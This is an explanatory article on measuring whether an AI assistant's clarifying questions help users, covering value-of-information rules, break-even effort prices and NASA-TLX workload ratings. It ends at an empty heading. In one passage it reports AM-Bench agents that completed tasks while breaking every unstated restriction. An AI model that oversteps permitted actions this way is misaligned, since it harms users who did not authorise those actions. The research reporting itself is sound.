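# How to measure whether an AI assistant's clarifying questions help its users

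## What a clarifying assistant does and what accuracy leaves out

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user, before or during a task, to learn something the request left open. Suppose someone types "book a table for Friday evening" into an assistant that can make restaurant reservations. The request leaves out the number of guests, the part of town and the price, so a table for two in an expensive place across the river would fit it as well as a table for six around the corner. Researchers call such a request underspecified. The assistant can guess and book, or it can first ask "For how many people?" Answering always takes the user a little effort, while a guess inconveniences the user only if it turns out wrong.

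An assistant that asks clarifying questions is a kind of mixed-initiative interface, in which either the user or the machine can take the next step. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these interfaces with ordinary search engines, where the user always starts and the engine only responds. A system that asks a clarifying question takes the initiative for a turn or two, and the initiative returns to the user once the question is answered.

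Until recently, chat assistants hardly ever asked clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Su and Cardie put 1,000 factual questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than half of the questions were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three versions. Even the models that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, although most of the ten could often recognise ambiguity when prompted to judge it. Agents that carry out longer tasks ask more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with its programming agent Claude Code, found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic added that some of those questions may be unnecessary or badly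 timed, and counting them can't show whether they are.

### What the questions are about

The restaurant request can lead to four kinds of question. If the user had written "next Friday", the assistant might have to ask which Friday that is, which is a question about meaning. Asking whether the user would rather eat Thai or Italian food is a question about preferences. Asking how many guests are coming is a question about a missing fact, which the user knows and the assistant does not. If the restaurant requires a non-refundable deposit, the assistant may need to ask permission to proceed even if it understands the request perfectly.

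Research on search has mostly dealt with meaning and preferences. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test set of ambiguous requests, includes an example of each: "Please tell me about the seal" and "Recommend a good movie". The kinds overlap. Zamani and colleagues describe one scheme, based on how people reworded their web searches, that counts the user's age and location as preferences, while the classification above would count them as missing facts.

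Programming work produces a different mix. Anthropic had its model classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped in a sample of half a million turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), which is a preference question. Another 21% of stops sought diagnostic information or test results, and 12% sought missing credentials or access. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, and 11% asked for approval before an action. These probably take different amounts of effort to answer, since a user may be able to choose between two approaches after a moment's thought but may have to leave the conversation and run something to get a test result.

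Questions about permission are easy to overlook because an agent can usually finish the task without asking them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions that blurred or removed part of the goal, the context or the constraints. When the instructions left out the restrictions on what the agent might do, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with full instructions, but every completed run in that condition broke a restriction. Agents rarely asked when the constraints were unclear, and a score based only on task completion would not have revealed the violations.

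### Common ground and shared effort

A request can be underspecified without being careless. Psychologists of language explain this with the idea of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe conversation as a continuous effort to add to common ground. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She responds with a brief clarifying question, "have a car?", and answers no only after he says "yeah". They stop checking once they both believe that she has understood him "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip.

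How much checking people do depends on how much effort it takes. Clark and Brennan adopt a principle from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) that the two parties try to keep their joint effort low, counting the work both of them do from the start of an utterance until both accept it. Saying something incomplete and letting the partner help can take less work overall than composing a perfect request, so a user who types "book a table for Friday evening" may be behaving sensibly. But speakers also prefer to fix their own utterances before a partner prompts them, since each extra turn adds to the work. A clarifying question is worth asking if it saves more joint effort than it adds.

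Clark and Brennan also describe how the burdens of conversation are divided. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, the listener has to receive and understand it, and both share the rest, including delays and changes of speaker. When an assistant asks a question, the division seems uneven. The user has to read the question, work out what it is getting at, compose a reply and type it, while the assistant uses only computing time. Two people talking both have a reason to keep the exchange short, but an assistant has none unless its designers build one in, which they are unlikely to do if their tests never measure the user's effort.

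### The standard evaluation

Most tests of clarifying assistants work the same way. Researchers take a request with a known right answer, hide part of the request, and give the assistant the rest. If the assistant asks about the hidden part, a stand-in for the user supplies it. The researchers then grade the assistant's final answer.

An early version comes from research on search engines. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues (2019) built a collection called Qulac from 198 web queries and 762 "facets", the different things a person typing the query might want. For example, two people may both type "dinosaur" when only one of them wants books. Paid crowd workers wrote questions for each query. Workers then answered the questions as if they wanted one particular facet, which produced more than 10,000 question-answer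 pairs. Because the answers are stored, researchers can test a system without live users. The system picks a question, receives the stored answer, adds both to the query and ranks the web pages again.

Qulac scores that new ranking, for instance by whether the top page suits the facet. It did in about 19% of cases with the query alone, and in about 50% with the best available question and its answer. The 50% is a ceiling, because choosing the best question required knowing the answers beforehand. In a larger set of runs that included longer conversations, the worst available question lowered the figure from 18% to under 15%, so a bad question can reduce accuracy. The score leaves out the effort of replying. The team did track the crowd workers' keystrokes, but to catch careless submissions.

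Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, apply the recipe to language models with a benchmark called AskBench. The half of it that concerns missing information has 400 questions from existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. A language model removes or blurs details in each question and lists what it took out. In one illustration, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain turns into "a patient" with chest pain. Another language model then serves as user and examiner. It decides whether each message from the tested system is a question or a final answer, reveals only the details that the system asks for, and marks the final answer against the hidden original. The system normally gets three turns and has to answer on the last. (The other half of AskBench plants false claims in the question and tests whether the system corrects them.)

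AskBench reports accuracy and two measures of how the system asks questions. Coverage is the share of answered cases in which the system had obtained every listed detail before it answered. The redundant-question rate is the share of all cases in which the system asked at least one unnecessary question after it already had every detail. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of a small model that had nearly the same accuracy, but the one that scored 0.615 asked a redundant question in 3% of cases and the one that scored 0.617 did so in 14%. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the version that asks redundant questions more often.

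Even so, the rate captures little of how much needless questions bother users. It counts a case with two needless questions the same as a case with one, and it leaves out pointless questions asked before the list is complete. On a separate set of tasks, the original model responded directly to every clearly specified task, while the two trained versions did so for only 62.5% and 50%. The published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there were probably very few such tasks, but it is still worrying that the trained versions more often questioned users who had left nothing out.

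Other recent benchmarks also fail to measure the user's effort. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a simulated user (a program that plays the user) gives a prepared reply if the system's question matches the expected one, and a judge model marks the final answer yes or no. In the benchmark from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a single question that touches several hidden details gets all of them in one reply, so the system isn't penalized for packing questions together, and no person has to type the long answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) does penalize interaction, but its current penalty mainly reflects the amount of text the assistant processes and produces. Processing and producing that text costs the company running the assistant money, but the amount is a poor guide to how much work the user did.

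### Three assistants and the time they cost

An invented example shows how much the omission can matter. Three assistants each handle the same 100 requests. Assistant A never asks a question and gets 85 right. Assistant B asks one question on every request and gets 95 right. Assistant C asks one question on 20 of the requests and gets 94 right. Suppose a question takes the user 30 seconds to read and answer, and a wrong answer takes 4 minutes to notice and correct.

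| Assistant | Right answers | Questions | Minutes on questions | Minutes on wrong answers | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, never asks | 85 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, always asks | 95 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| C, asks sometimes | 94 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 34 |

B ranks first on accuracy but last on lost time, behind even A, the assistant that never asks. B's users spend 40 more minutes on questions than C's users do and get one more right answer. C does well because it mostly asks questions when they make a difference. Its 20 questions gain nine right answers over A, while B's 100 gain ten. A is the comparator, the alternative behaviour that asking is compared with. Without it, nobody could tell how many of B's right answers came from its questions.

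The ranking depends on how heavily we count a needless question and a silent error. Four minutes is a fair guess for the time lost to a wrong restaurant booking, but far too little for a wrong figure that ends up in a medical paper. *CLARA* (2026), a study of a system for plain-language questions about cancer genomics data, met this problem in one of its tests. The system asked needlessly on 13 queries whose results were stable, and missed none where the result depended on the interpretation. A rival machine-learning system was much more accurate overall and interrupted far less, but it failed to ask about one query where the interpretation mattered. Which system is better depends on how much harm a silent error does. It may also depend on the user, and *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) bases the decision to ask partly on how much the particular user values speed over care.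 Decision theory calls what a question can gain the value of information, which has to be weighed against the user's time, among other things.

### What else is missing

Thirty seconds is a rough measure of what a question does to a person, and a fuller account needs at least five quantities. Effort, or user burden, is the time and the mental and physical work it takes to read a question, answer it and recover from it. Interruption cost is the part of that burden that comes from being pulled away from another activity and having to find one's place again. Satisfaction is the user's opinion of the exchange, which can be low even when the answer is right. Trust is how dependable users say or believe the assistant is, and a question may raise it by making the assistant seem careful or lower it by making the assistant seem slow-witted. Reliance is what users do with the output, such as accepting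 it unchanged, and it is appropriate when they accept correct output and reject or repair faulty output.

These quantities need different kinds of evidence. Evaluators measure satisfaction and trust by asking users, usually in a questionnaire. They have to measure reliance by observing what users do, such as whether they accept, edit or discard the answer. Time spent and whether the table is booked for the right number of people are outcomes. Effort can be measured both by users' ratings and by the minutes they spend, and the two may not agree.

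*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions with human participants, recorded what participants did before asking what they thought. Participants first recorded their decisions about each response, then rated on seven-point scales how useful the response was and how mentally demanding they found it to evaluate. They answered questions about their trust in the assistant and satisfaction with it only at the end of the study. This order prevents the ratings from influencing the decisions, though making a decision may well influence the rating that follows. A user can call a question helpful but still accept the answer without looking at it, and then arrive at a restaurant with five people and a booking for two.

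## Weighing a better answer against the cost of a question

An evaluation has to measure how well an assistant chooses between guessing, asking, and leaving the task to the user. The outcome of a single case is a poor guide, because a sensible guess is sometimes wrong and a sensible question often just confirms what the assistant suspected. Decision theorists therefore judge a choice by its expected utility, the average value to the user of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

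### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this idea to software that offers help on its own initiative. He considers a single goal that the user may or may not have, such as scheduling a meeting, and writes p for the probability that the user has it, given the evidence. The system either acts or waits, and the user either wants the service or does not, so there are four outcomes. Each gets a utility u between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are then:

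EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

These are two straight lines when plotted against p, and they cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. The system should act when p is above p* and wait when p is below it.

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if they don't. Waiting is worth 1 if the user doesn't want the service and 0.5 if they do, since they can still do the job by hand. Acting and waiting then have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants the service is 67%, so the system should be at least two-thirds sure before it acts.

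Horvitz then adds dialogue as a third option, with its own pair of utilities. Asking a user who doesn't want the service usually does less harm than acting, but asking one who does want it is usually a bit worse than providing it. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants the service and 0.8 if not. The system should now wait if the probability that the user wants the service is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 89%, and act if it is above 89%.

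These thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is busy and asking is worth 0.2 less whether or not they want the action, the two thresholds in the example meet at 67%, and asking is never better than both acting and doing nothing. Horvitz also points out that an unwanted action is worse the more deeply the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers it.

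Horvitz built this analysis into LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and LookOut kept collecting examples from the user's behaviour. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing unless the user clicked its icon. If the probability was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help, and if the user was too busy to reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. Users could replace the default utilities with their own or set the two probability thresholds directly.

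LookOut could also do part of the job. When it couldn't work out a meeting's day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish. An evaluation that compares a question only with a full guess leaves out this option, which may be better than either. Horvitz didn't report testing whether LookOut's thresholds served users better than other settings would, so the paper supports the logic of the analysis but not any particular numbers.

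### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's analysis requires someone to supply the utility of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates it from what a language-model assistant would do with the answer. The value of information is how much better the outcome is expected to be if the assistant learns the answer before acting than if it acts now.

The assistant starts with a list of things the user might want, called intents, and gives each intent θ a probability b(θ). These probabilities make up its belief, b. A utility U(θ, a) says how good action a would be for a user with intent θ. If the assistant acted now, it would choose the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now is:

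V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

Next the assistant drafts several possible questions. For each question q it predicts how likely each answer y is. It also works out the belief b_y that it would hold after hearing that answer, and the value of the best action under that new belief. The average over the possible answers is the expected value of acting after the question:

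V(after q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference between the two values. Subtracting a fixed cost c for each question gives the net value:

Net value of q = V(after q) − V(b) − c

If any question has a positive net value, the assistant asks the best one, updates its belief with the reply and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts. Dong and colleagues have the language model itself estimate the probabilities, write the questions and predict the replies. They allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions so that the assistant can list every possible answer.

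Under this rule, a question has value only if some answer to it would change what the assistant does. Asking which colour a shopper likes is worthless if the product comes in only one colour, even if the assistant has no idea what the shopper would say. Questions also tend to lose value as a conversation goes on, because earlier answers have settled the most important points. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which applies the same idea to questions in the middle of long tasks, describes how later and repeated questions bring smaller and smaller gains.

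### An example in minutes

Suppose a user with two weekly meetings writes "move the weekly meeting to Thursday". Moving the right meeting saves the user 10 minutes. Moving the wrong one wastes 20 minutes, because the user has to apologise to everyone and move it back. If the assistant is 80% sure which meeting the user means, acting now saves 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes on average. If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it saves the full 10 minutes. The answer is therefore worth 6 minutes, before subtracting the time the user spends giving it. At 98% confidence, acting now saves 9.4 minutes on average, and the answer is worth only 0.6.

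| Confidence | Minutes saved by acting now | Worth of a correct answer | Net value if the question costs half a minute | Net value if it costs 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −4.4 |

A correct answer turns a 20-minute loss into a 10-minute gain whenever the guess would have been wrong, so it is worth 30 minutes times the probability of a wrong guess. Below 67% confidence, the assistant should leave the meetings alone if it can't ask, so the answer is worth the full 10 minutes. The assistant should skip a question that takes half a minute only when it is more than 98.3% sure of its guess, but for a question that takes 5 minutes, perhaps because the user has to look something up, 83.3% is enough. An assistant that always asks below 90% confidence would ask too few of the short questions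 and too many of the long ones.

When the assistant is 80% confident in its guess, four out of five questions will only confirm it. An evaluator who reads the transcripts and marks those questions as unnecessary will conclude that the assistant asks far too much, even though each question was worth 6 minutes on average when the assistant asked it. A fair test compares the total time saved by all the questions with the total time they took.

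So far the user has always answered correctly, but real users misread questions, answer in a hurry or don't know the answer. If their answers are right only 90% of the time, an assistant that follows them saves 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes on average. At 80% confidence the answer is worth 3 minutes instead of 6, so the half-minute question is still worth asking but the 5-minute one no longer is. At 98% confidence the question is worth nothing, because even if the user names the other meeting, the assistant should remain about 84% sure of its first guess and act on it. If it followed the answer instead, the user would lose 2.4 minutes on average, plus the time spent replying.

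Some questions get no usable answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, found that as the number of questions rose, a smaller share of them could be answered and the success rate levelled off. An evaluation in which the user always knows the answer will therefore overstate the value of asking questions.

Asking is also less valuable when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the user notices at once that the wrong meeting has moved and can fix it with a two-minute reply. A wrong guess then still saves 8 minutes, compared with 10 for a correct one. Acting at 80% confidence saves 9.6 minutes on average, so the user's answer to a question would save only another 0.4 minutes, less than the half minute it takes to give. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include the possibility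 of correction in their rule. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, first with the assistant's answer ending the conversation and then with users able to correct it. With a small Llama model, their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct the answer, while all the other methods needed more. Many benchmarks end when the assistant gives its answer, so they will overstate the value of asking in settings where users can easily correct mistakes.

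### How well the rule works in practice

A language model has to estimate every quantity in the rule, and it may do so badly. Dong and colleagues tested their version on four tasks:

- guessing an animal from a set of 100, with 1 point for a correct guess
- diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, with 10 points for a correct diagnosis
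- choosing which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing that user's choices in five earlier rounds
- buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request

The researchers compared the rule with four simpler policies. One never asked questions, another asked a fixed number, and a third told the model to decide whether it was confident enough to stop. The fourth kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each task and cost.

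The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is impressive for a method that needs no tuning, because in practice nobody could try nine thresholds on their users and keep the best one. But they seem to count some narrow losses as ties. For example, when GPT-4.1 played the two guessing games at a cost of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 points, while always asking a fixed number of questions scored 14.40.

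The rule failed more clearly when questions had a higher cost. In runs on the guessing games with Gemini, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 per question, but lost by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At the highest cost, the best policy was never to ask. An assistant with accurate estimates would have asked no questions there, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

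Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. In the meeting example, an assistant that claims to be 98% sure but is right only 80% of the time will value an answer at 0.6 minutes when it is worth 6. An evaluator can check for this overconfidence by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with how often it is right.

Two games show the benefit of considering the stakes. In the diagnosis game, the model reached 90% confidence in irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong, and the confidence-threshold policy would have stopped there. Under the rule, further information was worth 0.70 points, well above the cost of 0.05, so the assistant kept asking until it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation. In the animal game, the assistant stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca with only 55% confidence,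 while the threshold policy would have continued to the seventeenth question. Dong and colleagues picked these games as illustrations, so they do not show how often such cases occur.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the rule for customer-service and shopping assistants, with worse results. The adapted rule did not reduce the burden on simulated users compared with letting the assistants ask freely. Among the questions it approved, its estimates of value did not correlate with a separate judge model's ratings. However, it valued a question by how much the answer would raise the probability of the leading interpretation, which leaves out the stakes. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result does not test the original method in its original setting.

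None of these studies measured how much of a burden a question is to a person. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty c themselves, at between 0.01 and 0.20 points, and deducted the same amount for every question. At 0.05 points, a correct diagnosis is worth as much as avoiding 200 questions, and patients had no say in that rate. They call the fixed penalty a simplification and suggest refining it through research with users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also chose their own penalties. In their question-answering test, messages carry no penalty up to a set number of words, after which the penalty rises steadily. The experiments show that an assistant can respond sensibly to a stated penalty, but not how large that penalty should be.

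### The break-even valuation

An evaluator who doesn't know the price can work backwards and find the price at which the verdict would change. Zhang and colleagues write the utility of a session as R − λA, where R is the score for the outcome, A is the user's effort and λ is the price of one unit of effort. The break-even valuation is the price at which two assistants, one asking more and one asking less, are equally good. To find it, divide the difference in outcome by the difference in effort:

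λ* = (R of the assistant that asks more − R of the other) / (A of the assistant that asks more − A of the other)

Users who value their effort above the break-even value λ* are better off with the assistant that asks less. If that assistant also gets the better outcome, it is better however much users value their effort, so there is no break-even value to report.

In the example of the three invented assistants, a wrong answer loses the user 4 minutes. B, which always asks, gets one more right answer than C, which asks sometimes, but it asks 80 more questions. One more right answer saves 240 seconds, so B and C break even at 3 seconds per question. C gets nine more right answers than A, which never asks, and asks 20 questions to do so, so C and A break even at 108 seconds per question. B is therefore best if a question takes less than 3 seconds to deal with, C is best between 3 and 108 seconds,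 and A is best above that. The earlier comparison assumed 30 seconds per question, but that figure could be badly wrong and C would still be best.

Zhang and colleagues calculated break-even valuations for eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. They measured effort in units of roughly one clear and necessary question, and counted a confusing or pointless question as up to three units. Limiting the assistants to three questions lowered the outcome score by 2.8 points out of 100 compared with letting them ask freely. The limit breaks even if avoiding one unit of effort is worth about 1.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 2.4), so it suits someone who would give up 5 points to avoid a typical question but not someone who would give up only half a point.

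### Whether attention has a price

The main objection to this approach is that users may have no settled view of how to weigh interruptions against errors. Few people have considered how many wrong bookings they would accept to avoid a hundred questions. If an evaluator asks, they will probably make up a figure on the spot, and it may depend on the wording of the question or their mood. Results calculated from that figure would look much more precise than they are.

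Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid different kinds of interruption in different situations, and found them comfortable answering. But people who are comfortable naming a price might still name a different one later. A better test of these prices would be to ask the same people again after a month, or to check whether their choices match the prices they gave.

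*Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) offers some evidence from people's choices. Participants played a board game with a partner who shared their score. The partner could not see where its own goal had moved and could interrupt once to ask. Answering used up a turn for both players. Because the game has fixed rules, the researchers could calculate how much each interruption would help the team. The size of that benefit was a major influence on whether people accepted the interruption. When the benefit was less clear-cut, their view of the interruption also depended on whether they believed the partner was a human or a computer. People therefore seem to weigh the benefit against the lost turn sensibly in easy cases, but in close ones their judgement shifts with things that have no effect on the score. This fits the objection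 fairly well, though a board game is very different from office work.

The usual reply is that an evaluator can avoid choosing a single penalty for effort by publishing outcome and effort separately, giving the break-even penalty, and showing which assistant wins at each of a range of penalties. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues plot correctness minus a penalty per clarification, which shows where one method overtakes another. Zhang and colleagues list the best limit on questions at several penalties. Averaged over their eight models, asking without a limit was best when each unit of effort deducted 1 point, a limit of two questions was best at 2 or 3 points, and a limit of one was best at 5 or 10.

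How much a range of penalties helps depends on whether the break-even point falls within it. For GPT-6 Astra, the most efficient asker in that study, a limit of three questions was best at every listed penalty from 1 to 5 points, so a user with only a vague idea of the right penalty could still choose. For Grok 4.3, asking freely was best at 1 point, but asking a single question was best at 2. In a case like that, the range shows that the best policy depends on the user, but it can't identify one policy for everyone. It may be sensible to let users choose how often the assistant asks, as LookOut did with its adjustable thresholds.

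Even a range of weights for user effort assumes that each unit of effort matters equally, while the tenth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. It also assumes that users would accept a worse outcome to save some amount of effort, but some would not, for instance when the assistant is about to delete their files. It is better to require permission for such actions, and to use the weights to compare only the assistants that ask for it.

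## Measuring the effort of reading and answering questions

All of these calculations need a number for the user's effort. The simplest method is to count the assistant's questions. Evaluators can also time users' replies, ask users how hard they had to work, or find out what users would give up to avoid a question. These methods reflect the user's effort more closely than a count does, but they take evaluators more work and still miss some of that effort.

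### Counting questions

Evaluators can count questions from the log alone, but they first have to decide whether to count messages or individual questions. "What size do you take, and is there a price limit?" is one message with two questions. Zhang and colleagues found that just over half of the question messages in their customer-service and shopping tests contained more than one question. When they allowed the assistant only one question message per session, the share rose to 64%. Counting messages therefore understates how much an assistant asks if it puts several questions in one message. The distortion was small in these tests, where the limit cut messages by 70% and individual questions by 68%.

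Evaluators also have to decide whether to count questions the assistant is required to ask. For example, an airline's assistant may have to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. Zhang and colleagues left out these required requests, although an assistant with no limit on asking averaged 3.4 of them per session, compared with 2.8 question messages that counted. The one-message limit reduces effort by 73% when required requests are left out, but by 38% when they are included. In the phone-support tasks, GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 counted messages per session and nearly 12 required ones that weren't counted. Leaving out required requests makes sense for comparing two assistants that follow the same rules, but it badly understates how much the customer had to do.

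The bigger problem is that a count treats all questions the same, however much work they take to answer. It also doesn't measure whether the answers helped. On the phone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 question messages per session and gained 5.5 points (out of 100) over its score when it couldn't ask. GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

### Words, seconds and skipped questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) mentions the number of words the user types as one possible measure of effort. A word count distinguishes "yes" from a paragraph about one's hobbies, but it leaves out the work of reading the question and finding the answer. An order number is one word, for example, even if the user has to search through old emails for it.

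Time measures the combined effort of reading, thinking, searching and typing. Li and colleagues gave each participant five minutes with an assistant and measured how much better it could predict the participant's preferences after each minute. They subtracted the time participants spent waiting for the language model. This is right for comparing questions, but a company choosing a product should include waiting time, because its customers will have to wait too.

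Response times also include any time the user spends doing something else, so a few long pauses can distort an average. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) timed people as they filled in different versions of a questionnaire. The seven people with the longest version took 252 seconds on average, but their median was 156 seconds, almost twice that of the ten people with the shortest version. Even so, time pressure contributed little to the workload that either group reported. The clear difference was in frustration, with a median of 70 out of 100 for the long version and 40 for the short one. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that researchers shouldn't use response time as a measure of annoyance.

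Users may skip a question they find too much trouble. Li and colleagues told participants that they could skip questions that were too broad or made them uncomfortable. Skipping takes a second or two, so the most burdensome questions can have the shortest response times. Evaluators should therefore report the share of skipped questions next to the times. Ideally, they would also let users select a reason for skipping, since some users skip because they don't know the answer and others because answering is too much work. The share of skipped questions will still miss users who type anything just to get past a question.

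### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used questionnaire for felt effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which grew out of aviation research in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treat workload as what it costs a person to reach a certain level of performance, so it depends on the person as well as the task. Participants rate six things from 0 to 100:

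- mental demand, or how much thinking the task took
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or how rushed the pace was
- performance, or how successful they were, from good (0) to poor (100)
- effort, or how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration, or how irritated, discouraged or stressed they felt

The simplest score, known as raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings. The original procedure also weights them. Participants look at all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

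Weighted score = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Here is an invented user who has just answered a series of rather pointless questions:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Mental demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Temporal demand | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 845 |

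The raw score is 240 / 6 = 40, and the weighted score is 845 / 15 ≈ 56. The two scores can differ by a similar amount in real data. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's study, the group that filled in the longest version of the questionnaire had a weighted score of 65 and a raw score of 52 for one task. One study's weighted scores are therefore not comparable with another's raw scores.

It isn't clear that the weights improve the measurement. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 550 studies, 29 of which had compared raw and weighted scores. Raw scores were sometimes more, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive to differences in workload, and she concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". *Weight watchers*, a critique of the weighting, points out that participants have no direct way to rate two scales as equally important. If their choices are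 consistent, the top scale always gets a third of the total weight and the bottom scale gets none, as in the table.

For short exchanges with an assistant, the raw version is probably the better choice. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's participants took a median of 81 seconds to complete it, compared with 156 for the full procedure. Many clarifying questions take less time than that to answer, so evaluators should give the form once at the end of a task, not after every question.

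However, averaging six scales can hide the effect of a question, because some scales, such as physical demand, hardly change when a user types an answer. If pointless questions raise frustration by 30 points and nothing else, the raw score rises by only 5. Hart considers the separate ratings a strength of the questionnaire because they help designers find the source of a problem. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo reply that testing several scales separately requires a statistical correction, since each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by choosing one or two scales in advance, and mental demand and frustration seem the obvious candidates. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether the ratings should be combined into one number at all.

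The ratings are also relative. Hart warns that people's ratings of a task depend on what they did just before it, and that they adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks in the study. There is also no agreed point at which workload becomes too high. A score of 40 for an assistant that asks questions therefore means little until similar people have rated the comparator under the same conditions. The ratings also rely on memory. Hart and Staveland note that people rarely put numbers on their impressions of workload and that each moment's experience soon replaces the last, so a rating at the end of a long session may not reflect an irritating question near the beginning.

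In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found widespread problems in how researchers used the questionnaire and analysed the results. In their own experiment with a typical computer task, they found little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with another workload questionnaire or detected the differences that researchers care about. Hart's review was much more favourable, but most of its studies came from settings such as cockpits, control rooms and cars, and only 7% concerned computer users. The difference in workload between landing an aircraft in good and bad weather is far larger than the difference between answering one clarifying question and none. Equal NASA-TLX scores for two assistants are therefore weak evidence that the questions added no effort.

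### Ratings from people who answered questions

Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on felt effort, because their 388 participants rated an exchange they had just had. Each participant conveyed their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a description, while others answered yes/no questions, answered open-ended questions or judged made-up examples, all from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Afterwards they rated how mentally demanding this had been from 1 to 7, in wording taken from NASA-TLX.

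Answering GPT-4's questions took no more effort than writing a description, and often took less. Yes/no questions and examples were especially easy. It takes less thought to say whether you like articles about health than to list everything you like to read.

The result depends heavily on what the questions were compared with. Participants in the writing group had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in as much detail as they could. Most users of an assistant type a short request and expect an answer, so for them the questions come on top of the request. The study is good evidence that questions can replace a long prompt with no extra mental effort, but it doesn't show that adding questions to a short prompt requires no extra effort. It also measured mental demand but not frustration, which a badly chosen question would probably increase.

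The study also shows why the timing of a rating matters. People who described their taste in articles rated their descriptions an average of 5.3 out of 7 for coverage. After they had judged some actual articles, the average fell to 3.9. Similarly, users who rate the effort of a short prompt before they see the result will leave out the work of correcting it.

### Prices from choices

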